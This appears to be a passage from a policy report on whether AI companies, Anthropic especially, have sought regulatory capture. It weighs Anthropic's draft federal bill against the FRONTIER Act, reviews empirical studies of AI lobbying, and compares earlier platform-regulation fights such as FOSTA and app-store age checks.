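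Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He wrote that AI systems are powerful and that their makers do not fully understand them. He compared them to the shapes a child fears in a dark bedroom, except that when people turn on the light they find real creatures instead of a chair or a pile of clothes. He said he was deeply afraid and urged the public to press AI companies to share more of what they know.

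David Sacks replied the next day, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture by fear-mongering. Pietsch quotes him calling the company "principally responsible" for the wave of state regulation. His complaint about startups amounts to the first claim, that safety rules shut out rivals.

Clark called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder, he told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He would have preferred one federal standard. He also wrote that simple rules, with thresholds to protect startups, could benefit the whole industry, and compared them to the labels on food and medicine.

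A week later Amodei published a longer statement. He said that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense. He added that the company had supported an exemption from SB 53 for businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also quoted Vance and agreed with him that policy should maximize helpful uses of AI, such as medical research, and minimize harmful ones.

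The exemption is a good answer to the charge as Sacks made it. If Anthropic had wanted to burden startups, it would have opposed the exemption or at least kept quiet about it. The point about customers is weaker because it applies only to startups that build their products on Claude. Startups that train their own models compete with Anthropic, and only the revenue threshold protects them.

Clark gave critics stronger evidence when he said that he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that he thought had happened to nuclear power. He was suggesting that modest rules now might prevent severe ones later. This argument for light regulation is closer to Richard Olney's advice to the railroads than to a plan to shut out competitors. It might still be right, because hasty laws passed after a disaster can be bad laws. Any capture in SB 53 is therefore more likely to have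 weakened regulation than to have created entry barriers. Even the evidence for weakening is thin, because California had no such law before and Anthropic was asking for more than its competitors were.

During the same dispute, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that AI safety groups had traditionally been allies of the left and were trying to "sneak in" national laws through California. This accusation is closer to the third claim, that safety serves a political side. But Krishnan was describing the alliances of the law's advocates, and he did not identify anything in SB 53 that would treat one party's supporters worse than the other's for the same conduct.

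### Money on both sides

Companies and investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and reported raising $125 million by the end of that year. Its leaders say they want one national framework instead of differing state laws. Their first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

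Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his December post, Amodei described this sort of spending, and the company's work against several attempts to override state laws, as resistance to the super PAC Leading the Future. By these figures, the super PAC had raised about six times as much as Anthropic gave.

Donors to Leading the Future may sincerely believe that fifty sets of rules would slow a valuable technology. The test is whether they would accept a federal law as strict as the state laws it replaced. Bores's bill exempted small developers, so protecting startups does little to explain why the group targeted him first. This is the clearest case so far of an effort that fits weakening capture, although it relies more on money than on safety talk.

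Anthropic's donation does not fit an attempt to weaken regulation, because a company that wanted soft rules would not normally pay to elect people who want strict ones. It could fit entry-barrier capture if the resulting laws burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic. If the laws applied only above a high revenue threshold, those rivals would have to be other large developers, which can afford their own lobbyists.

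### Anthropic asks for a power to block models

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency. In June Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained that it had previously been hard to know what risks would appear or how to test for them, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless costs and missed the real dangers. He thought this had changed with Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose ability to find security flaws had alarmed governments. He now wanted rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, with

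- mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research,
- a government power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks in those areas, with protections against political favouritism, and
- evaluation either by a government agency or by private bodies that the government authorizes and inspects.

On paper this was a large step, because Anthropic was asking for an outside inspector and a regulator with real power, and would be subject to both. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted state laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal.

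The company also had reasons to want a say in the rules at the time. TNW's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, while Congress was negotiating over state AI laws. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock observes that the government was using powers of doubtful legality that were not designed for AI, and that the company got no due process. So by the summer Anthropic had its own reason to fear a government blocking power, even though it had publicly argued for one.

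### The FRONTIER Act

Meanwhile, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had been negotiating a federal bill, and in June they released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft's main provisions would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to audits by licensed private bodies.

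Bullock called the draft the best federal attempt so far but still thought Congress should reject it as written. For three years, it would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. He would have accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, incidents and audits with stronger federal ones, but he expected courts to read "specifically regulating" as covering more than those rules. The bill also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. Opposition also came from Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter".

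A revised version became the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced on July 23 with six sponsors, three from each party (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill imposes greater duties on larger developers, and only "very large" ones need continuing assessments by licensed verifiers, according to BillTrack50. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called it an improvement on the June draft but said it needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The bill went to committee. Saxena reported that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17 (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

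### The leaked Anthropic draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on October 16, 2026. The table sets it beside the FRONTIER Act.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Harm that justifies it | Over $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control | Over $1 billion in property damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
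| How soon | The risk must be imminent and foreseeable | The risk must be imminent |
| Outside evaluators | Register with the department and certify themselves | Need a licence |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides them, without that extra restriction |

The harm thresholds, which attracted a lot of attention, are nearly the same in Anthropic's draft and the congressional FRONTIER Act. Anthropic took its figures from California law, and PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives the same figures for the congressional bill. Both bills would leave a model on the market if it seemed likely to cause, say, $300 million in damage but no deaths. Objections to the thresholds in Anthropic's draft therefore apply to the FRONTIER Act as well.

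The bills differ more in who can suspend a model and how quickly. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can help attackers shut down hospitals across a region. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the model that day. Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to prepare its own case and persuade a judge. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, as Hashim reports, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft also barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety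 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The rules for evaluators had a similar weakness. A developer could choose and pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but the evaluator would presumably still want the developer to hire it again. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. He had made the same complaint about the new Illinois law, where he thought the state lacked the capacity to supervise auditors. The federal government has that capacity, but Anthropic's draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. If the rules turned out to be too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

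The draft bill that Anthropic circulated was weaker than what it had asked for in public. Amodei's June essay described evaluators that the government would authorize and inspect, but the draft let evaluators certify themselves. He had compared the system he wanted to the FAA, which aircraft makers have to satisfy before passengers board. Under the draft, the government would have to find a danger and then convince a court. Anthropic had also said that state laws should survive unless Congress matched the rigour of the company's proposal, but the draft overrode several state laws in exchange for a weaker version of that proposal.

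Hashim did say the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. It had good provisions on security at AI companies, and it covered models that escape containment and AI that automates AI research. A company that only wanted to avoid rules would be unlikely to propose these provisions.

### Anthropic's answer

An Anthropic spokesperson first said that the company's draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After a weekend of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, gave a fuller answer. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces that answer and disputes it.

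Cimino said the text put Anthropic's June framework into legislative language because congressional offices had asked to see it, and that it left out newer ideas the company was still developing. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating whether a developer can shut a model down. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. He was less willing to compromise on blocking models. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and open to abuse, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, as they do with urgent workplace dangers. He added that the government would keep its export controls and other national security powers.

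Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied that a mistake with frontier AI, unlike an ordinary workplace hazard, might be impossible to undo. He added that US workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He preferred a formal power to stop the model at once, followed by a quick challenge in court.

In his December post, Amodei admitted that it was a mistake to package the text so that it looked like a complete bill and to write the preemption clause so broadly. He said he had not read the draft himself because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. But he defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency becomes more rigorous when it must justify its decisions to a judge. If it can block models at will, it never has to develop a disciplined process and may end up approving things too easily.

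That may well be true of agencies over the long run, but it is an argument for judicial review, which Mowshowitz also wanted. The disagreement is over whether the model stays available while the court decides. If a wrongful suspension costs a developer two weeks of sales and a wrongful delay leads to several hundred deaths, the delay is clearly the worse error. It is less clear which error is worse if officials can suspend a model whenever its maker annoys the president, a possibility Anthropic had reason to consider after losing Fable 5 in June.

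The draft fits weakening capture better than anything else Anthropic has proposed. It does not fit entry-barrier capture, because every frontier developer would have received the same protection from the Commerce Department. The draft was stricter than existing federal law but weaker than the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own June essay. It was also only an attempt, because Congress has not passed it and policy has not changed in the way that Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires.

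### The November statement and what Anthropic has promised since

Criticism of Anthropic widened in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organized a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". Over 1,000 people signed within a week, objecting that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker signed, as did both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

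The statement is mainly about Anthropic's conduct, and it does not show that the company has captured anyone. It is still relevant to the second claim, because a government that trusts a company's voluntary promises has a problem if the company can drop them. It also shows that people can make the same accusation while agreeing on little. A safety researcher might sign because they think Anthropic's rules are too weak, and an accelerationist because they object to Anthropic wanting rules at all.

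In December Amodei committed Anthropic to supporting five measures: internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and a way to hold back models on safety grounds. Some of these come from his September 2026 call for AI companies to slow down. He wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states can exceed. He also said that Anthropic had used SB 53 as a starting point for pushing stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company had been important in passing the Illinois law, which he called the strongest in the country.

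These promises are specific enough to check. Anthropic has already split with Google and OpenAI by backing the Massachusetts proposal on independent evaluators, which is hard to explain as an effort to avoid rules. The federal floor will be a harder test because, as Cimino himself noted, some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not restrict regulation somewhere. Anthropic may have to choose between a federal bill that limits the states and no federal bill.

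## What interviews, news coding and public comments show about AI lobbying

Since 2024, several groups of researchers have looked for patterns in how the AI industry usually lobbies, which can't be inferred from a few well-known episodes involving Anthropic and OpenAI. They have interviewed people who work on AI policy, coded news articles, counted the sources in public comments and read transcripts of Senate hearings. Where their studies record what companies want, it is usually weaker rules or none, though that result is partly due to where the researchers looked.

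### What policy experts saw in early 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke to a congressional staffer, a former staffer, five academics and researchers, and people from ten think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations, four of them in Europe. They didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

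The experts first said what they thought AI regulation should achieve and what companies wanted from it. Then they looked at a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and picked the ones that mattered most in AI. These four came up most often:

| Form of influence | Interviews | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling legislators that regulation would lose an "arms race" with China |
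| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that depend on companies for computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Publicizing good uses of AI while withholding details of training data |

Agenda-setting often happens before anyone has drafted a bill. One expert complained that attention to text and image generation let police and military uses go ignored. Another said companies like to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military about its own statistics, which it knows better than anyone else and can always produce more of. Experts also mentioned companies' own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, because legislators may treat them as the starting point for a law. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful.

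Most of the experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Some also feared rules that pursue one goal, such as innovation, and neglect others. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

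A former congressional staffer said a large company might want a law that requires what it already does, because its competitors would have to spend money to catch up and it would not. This is close to entry-barrier capture. *Law Proofing the Future* makes the same argument and adds that such a standard can also hurt rivals whose systems have a different architecture. The argument is plausible, but it is about incentives and includes no count of how often companies succeed.

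These interviews are nearly three years old. At the time, nobody was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union, which may be why most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured US policy. The leading developers now have large businesses to protect, so one of the two reasons for doubting entry-barrier capture no longer holds. The other, the cost of training, still deters anyone who wants to build a frontier model, but it hardly applies to smaller developers who adapt existing models or release cheaper ones.

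The interviews also took place eighteen months before Leading the Future began, too early to capture the growth in political spending. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important form of influence, and one more expected them to become important.

### A hundred news articles

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do. It identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles.

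The team drew 25 of the articles at random from 100 about regulation and capture that experts on the project had shared over ten months. The other 75 came from a Google News search around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France, which returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters articles, because Reuters ranked highest for reliability in a study of news sites. They then filtered the headlines for words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" and "summit", removed irrelevant articles by hand, and sampled the 75 from the 181 that remained.

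The two sets give quite different pictures:

| Share of articles containing | Experts' collection (25) | Reuters (75) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| The claim that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |
| Complaints about red tape | 28% | 11% |
| No capture mechanism | 0% | 15% |

The experts had collected articles because they were about capture, so capture unsurprisingly appears in all of them. This selection makes the combined percentages hard to interpret. Lobbying appeared in 12 of the 100 articles, but it would have appeared in about 21 if the team had taken 50 articles from each source and each source's rate had stayed the same.

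The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two members of the team read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, had at least one in common for another 44, and had none in common for 35. For example, one reader coded a reported partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of the German government, and the other did not. The team then narrowed the definition of coercion to explicit threats and dropped the label in this case.

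The pairs settled all disagreements by discussion, and discarded a label if one reader still found the evidence insufficient. This is a reasonable way to catch mistakes, but it only shows agreement within this team, and a different team might well have arrived at a different set of 249.

A larger problem is that the list counts alleged lawbreaking as capture. Apart from forms of public persuasion, the most frequent entries were disregarding existing laws, in 17 articles, and misinterpreting them, in 14. These covered alleged breaches of copyright, privacy, antitrust and labour law. But a company that breaks a copyright law hasn't shaped that law in its own favour. Carpenter and Moss would look for evidence that policy had moved away from the public interest, which the coding doesn't require.

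Birhane and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs", and that it can't show whether any mechanism affected a regulation. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. That may be right, but they didn't collect the kind of evidence needed to support it.

The study is more useful as a record of the arguments people make for light regulation. About half of the articles contained at least one. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind another country, came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness (12). The argument that companies can regulate themselves through voluntary pledges was less common.

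### How a protective technique can limit oversight

Yew and Judge examine how a technical safeguard can itself reduce oversight, which a count of slogans would miss. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who studied file-sharing networks in 2003. The networks' developers had tried to design their software so that copyright law couldn't easily reach it. Wu distinguished this avoidance from attempts to change the law, which he saw mainly as lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use technology both to avoid the law and to change it.

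One of their examples is Google's response to a draft of the EU AI Act. The draft set requirements for the data used to build some AI systems and let authorities inspect the datasets directly. Google said that developers should prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and that doing so would make it difficult to prove compliance with the data requirements or give authorities access to the datasets.

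Federated learning, which is one such technology, illustrates the problem:

1. Each user's phone trains a copy of the model on the data stored there.
2. The phone sends the company the resulting adjustments to the model and keeps the data.
3. The company combines the adjustments from many phones into one model.
4. If a regulator asks to see the training data, the company has no dataset to hand over.

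Users gain some real privacy, but a regulator can no longer check in the obvious way whether, for example, a medical model learned from enough elderly patients. So Google's statement could be both true and convenient for Google.

Yew and Judge describe how such techniques affect oversight, but leave open whether a company adopts them to escape it. It would help to know whether the company offers the regulator another way to get the same information, such as running approved checks on the phones and reporting the totals. A company that cared only about privacy should not object to doing this.

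They treat testing AI models as a way of changing the law. Besides Anthropic's response to SB 1047, they cite OpenAI's 2023 advice to the US government to concentrate on helping such tests mature. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* interprets the government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a sign that the government had agreed to follow the industry's lead. Another interpretation, at least as likely, is that such agreements ought to make capture harder, because a government body that tests a model learns things the developer might otherwise have kept to itself.

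Yew and Judge picked their cases to illustrate a mechanism, so they can show that safety work sometimes helps a company resist regulation, but not how often this happens.

### What companies put in writing

When a US agency considers a new rule, it usually has to invite public comments. One worry is that companies use their superior knowledge to submit more technical material than the agency can check. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea by counting the sources that commenters cite.

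They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. After they removed anything shorter than two pages, near-duplicates and a few other categories, 2,664 comments remained. They used a language model to extract the citations, then estimated how many sources each kind of commenter would cite in a comment of typical length. Multiplying out their estimates gives:

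| Commenter | Sources cited |
| --- | --- |
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organizations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Businesses cited sources less often than every other kind of organization, which we would not expect if they were trying to overwhelm regulators with research. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as businesses did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

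They had also expected, wrongly, that businesses would cite their own work unusually often, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations. Of the 779 commenters, 38 produced 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses, while 13 were civil society organizations.

The study is good evidence against one route to capture. It is weaker evidence about influence in general, because a company can fill a comment with its own figures and cite nothing. Regulators may find those figures more useful than a list of articles. Tran and colleagues mention a survey in which former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Tran and colleagues also couldn't measure whether any comment changed a rule, since many of the 40 proceedings have not led to one.

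Tran and colleagues call businesses "issue advocates", meaning people who use evidence to narrow the choices towards a policy they favour. This goes slightly beyond their data, because they did not record which policies the commenters favoured. A company asking for a licensing system and one asking for no law at all would look the same in their results if they cited the same number of sources.

The industry's advantage may also be smallest in public comments. Businesses wrote 27% of the comments in the American sample. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports a similar mix in the Australian government's public consultation on AI, where 36% of the responses came from individuals, 24% from firms and 14% from non-profit groups. Private access is much less balanced. According to figures collected by Wei and colleagues, industry employed 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, and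 accounted for 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on the subject. They add that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If so, studies of public statements will make the industry look friendlier to regulation than it is.

### What senators heard

Hearings fall between public comments and private meetings, because anyone can watch but the committee chooses who speaks. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped the testimony into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead it to protect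 American interests and values.

The best evidence that witnesses influenced senators concerns AI's benefits, which senators described with less caution than witnesses had. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help with problems such as climate change and cancer, but that current systems could not do this. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

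In other cases it is hard to tell who influenced whom, because people outside the industry evidently held some of these beliefs too. Leach quotes Nvidia's chief scientist saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and then Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and the Nvidia witness at the third. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

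Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from the technology industry. The paper lists eight of the 21 purely as representatives of technology companies. It lists several others, such as Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academics and industry figures, so the industry share depends on how one classifies them.

The more important problem is that Leach doesn't discuss the federal licence Altman proposed at the first of these hearings. Leach writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power, but a licence might have done both. Leach does quote Altman's remark about protecting small companies and open-source developers, and criticizes it as rhetoric. The licence proposal was the clearest request for a barrier to entry in the series, so leaving it out makes the hearings look more uniformly hostile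 to regulation than they were.

Leach discusses a proposal from IBM's Christina Montgomery, who asked for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself, so that Congress could reduce the risks "without hindering innovation". Such rules could spare developers and burden the smaller companies downstream, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues, but a researcher who looked only at the language would code the proposal as weakening regulation.

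### How far the studies' designs explain the result

The studies differ in whether they could have detected entry-barrier capture at all.

| Study | Could it have recorded a company seeking rules that burden rivals? |
| --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Yes. Their definition of capture includes such rules, and they asked broadly what companies wanted. |
| Birhane and colleagues | Barely. None of the 27 mechanisms describes asking for stricter rules. |
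| Yew and Judge | Barely. They chose techniques that reduce oversight. |
| Tran and colleagues | No. They did not record what a comment asked for. |
| Leach | Yes, because the themes came from the transcripts, but the analysis passes over the licence. |

This makes the interviews the most informative of the five, even though they are the oldest. The experts could have named either kind of capture, and most named weak regulation. But the people most likely to notice a barrier to entry are those trying to enter the market, and Wei and colleagues' list of interviewees contains no startup founders or developers of downloadable models. It leans towards think tanks and advocacy groups, and people who have spent years arguing for AI rules will naturally worry more about not getting them than about rules that keep competitors out.

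News coverage has a different bias. A company that wants fewer rules can tell a reporter that regulation would stifle innovation, and the reporter will print it, but a company that wants to burden its rivals has a strong reason to talk about safety instead. The barrier it wants might be a few words in a definition, which would rarely make a headline. Even a perfect reading of Reuters would therefore find more weakening capture than entry-barrier capture, whatever companies were doing. The Reuters sample also omits the summer of 2024, when most of the industry was fighting SB 1047, and ends before the dispute over SB 53.

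Still, research design does not explain the whole result. The large companies' opposition to SB 1047 and Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores also support it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that large AI companies try to weaken rules more often than they try to strengthen them against rivals, though nobody has measured how much more often.

That conclusion gives only limited support to the claim that safety talk replaces binding rules. In the news articles, advocates of light regulation talked mostly about innovation, red tape and foreign competition, and seldom about the industry's own safety pledges. A company that wants to avoid a law apparently doesn't need to mention safety. The evidence that safety talk helps companies avoid laws is thinner, and consists mainly of Yew and Judge's examples and some interviewees' remarks about policies that companies had written for themselves.

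## What platforms asked for, and what the laws did to smaller rivals

Most AI safety laws are too new to have put any company out of business. Platform safety laws are older, and large platforms asked for some of them, so we can compare what those companies wanted with what later happened to smaller sites. A rule can favour large companies even if they fought it, so we need separate evidence of its effects.

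### Facebook backs FOSTA

In 2017 Congress considered the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act (SESTA), a bill to let victims and prosecutors take websites to court for helping sex traffickers. Section 230 had often blocked such cases. The bill's main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site that dominated the online market for commercial sex.

Many technology companies disliked the bill. In early November, the Internet Association, a trade group for Facebook, Google and other large companies, endorsed it after its authors changed some of the wording. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, endorsed it too a few days later. The Hill's *Facebook backs Senate sex trafficking bill* notes that the trade group changed its position just after members of Congress spent two days questioning Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian disinformation.

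Techdirt's *Will Sheryl Sandberg And Facebook Help Small Websites Threatened By SESTA?* (2017) argued that Facebook and Google could handle whatever SESTA did to them, while smaller sites would be at risk. Under the bill, a site could become liable for knowingly assisting traffickers. A site that reviews its users' posts is more likely to come across something suspicious, and a court may later decide that it knew about the trafficking. A large company can review more posts and pay lawyers to defend it when it misses something, but a dating site run by volunteers may find it safer to close.

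But Engine (2017), which represents startups, supported an amended House bill that December. Congress then added the Senate's language and passed the combined law, known as FOSTA. The vote was 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate, according to Consumer Watchdog, which had campaigned for the law. Given these majorities, Facebook's support probably made little difference to the final vote, though the trade group's change of position may have helped the bill earlier.

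The timing fits a wish to placate Congress at least as well as a plan to hurt small websites. FOSTA also worked against Facebook. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court drew some support from the law when it allowed three people to pursue part of their lawsuits against the company. They said traffickers had found them through its services when they were teenagers.

### Zuckerberg asks for regulation

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, called for new internet rules in March 2019, days after Facebook drew criticism because a gunman had livestreamed a mass shooting in New Zealand on the site (Los Angeles Times, *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg calls for more government regulation of internet*, 2019).

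In *Four Ideas to Regulate the Internet*, Zuckerberg (2019) proposed that outside bodies set standards for harmful content and measure companies against them. He wanted every major internet service to publish quarterly reports on what it removed, and more countries to adopt rules like the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Facebook already published such reports and had to obey the GDPR in Europe, so these rules would have cost it less than they would have cost a competitor starting from nothing.

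Zuckerberg also proposed data portability, which could have helped competitors by letting people take their information to another service, making it easier to leave Facebook. He said it should look more like using a Facebook account to sign in to another app than like downloading an archive. That would be convenient, but it might also keep Facebook involved after a user had moved elsewhere.

Congress did not pass the package. Britain and the EU later required platforms to have systems for dealing with harmful or illegal content, but Zuckerberg deserves little of the credit. Germany had passed NetzDG two years before his article, and the British government published its own plan for online safety nine days after it.

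Zuckerberg (2021), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, told a House committee that platforms should keep Section 230 protection for certain kinds of unlawful content only if they could show they had adequate systems for finding and removing it. A platform would not be liable just because its system missed a particular post. He suggested that a third party define "adequate", and said the definition could depend on a platform's size but should not cover encryption.

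Facebook had much of this already. It had more than 35,000 people working on safety and security, for services with over three billion users. At the same ratio, a platform with 3 million users would need 35 safety staff, and one with 30,000 users would need about a third of one employee's time. But a small forum that needs a detection system has to buy a whole one, and it may need someone on call at night however few members it has.

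The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that most services hosting users' posts lacked the technical, legal or human resources to build such systems. It added that size was only one factor in what a service could manage, and that a requirement based on size would punish growth. This is a fair criticism of Zuckerberg's proposal, but he offered to reduce the burden on small platforms, which makes it harder to believe that he was mainly trying to eliminate them, and the proposal was a greater threat to medium-sized competitors.

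Other large platforms wanted something different from Facebook. Fortune (2020) reported that Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, planned to tell senators in October 2020 that repealing Section 230 would hurt startups that couldn't afford to moderate on the scale of big companies. Twitter was much smaller than Facebook and had its own reasons to want the protection. Congress didn't adopt Facebook's proposal, so nobody can measure its effects.

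### Who should check a child's age

Parents and campaigners say social media exposes children to harmful material about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. In the dispute over age checks, large companies have mostly tried to shift the burden to one another. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says Apple and Google should check users' ages in their app stores, and compares an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' IDs. Apple says the app store is more like a mall, with Meta as the liquor store.

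Meta lobbied for laws in Utah and Louisiana that made app stores responsible for checking users' ages. By July 2025, legislators in 20 states had introduced similar bills with Meta's backing, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), which reprinted a Bloomberg investigation. Meta had also formed a coalition with Spotify and Match Group, which owns dating apps. Fortune described the coalition's purpose as taking on Apple and Google, including over age verification.

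Three people familiar with the funding told Bloomberg that Meta was also helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that campaigns for app-store age checks. Neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered questions about the funding, though Meta said the two had worked together. Pixel Envy's *Lobbying Firms Funded by Apple and Meta Are Duelling on Age Verification* describes the federal App Store Accountability Act as based on the alliance's model bill.

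The alliance supplied a memo on its own polling for a House hearing in December 2025, and groups including Latinos for Tennessee and the Indiana University College Republicans wrote letters supporting the bill. The hearing record also contains a letter from Apple about its tools for parents (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Even if Meta paid part of the alliance's costs, it may not have paid for the letters, and most of the signers presumably want to protect children. This fairly closely matches Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the two groups may have been in contact.

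Apple's side has used similar methods. The App Association, which Apple backs, ran ads in four states claiming that pornography companies were behind the app-store bills. The main lobby for those companies denied it, and app stores mostly ban pornography anyway.

The most important of these laws, in Texas, requires app stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. Developers must say which of four age groups their apps suit. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, comparing it to a requirement that bookstores check every customer's age at the door. An appeals court let Texas enforce it from late May 2026, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in July (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*). The laws in Utah and Louisiana had not taken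 effect by then.

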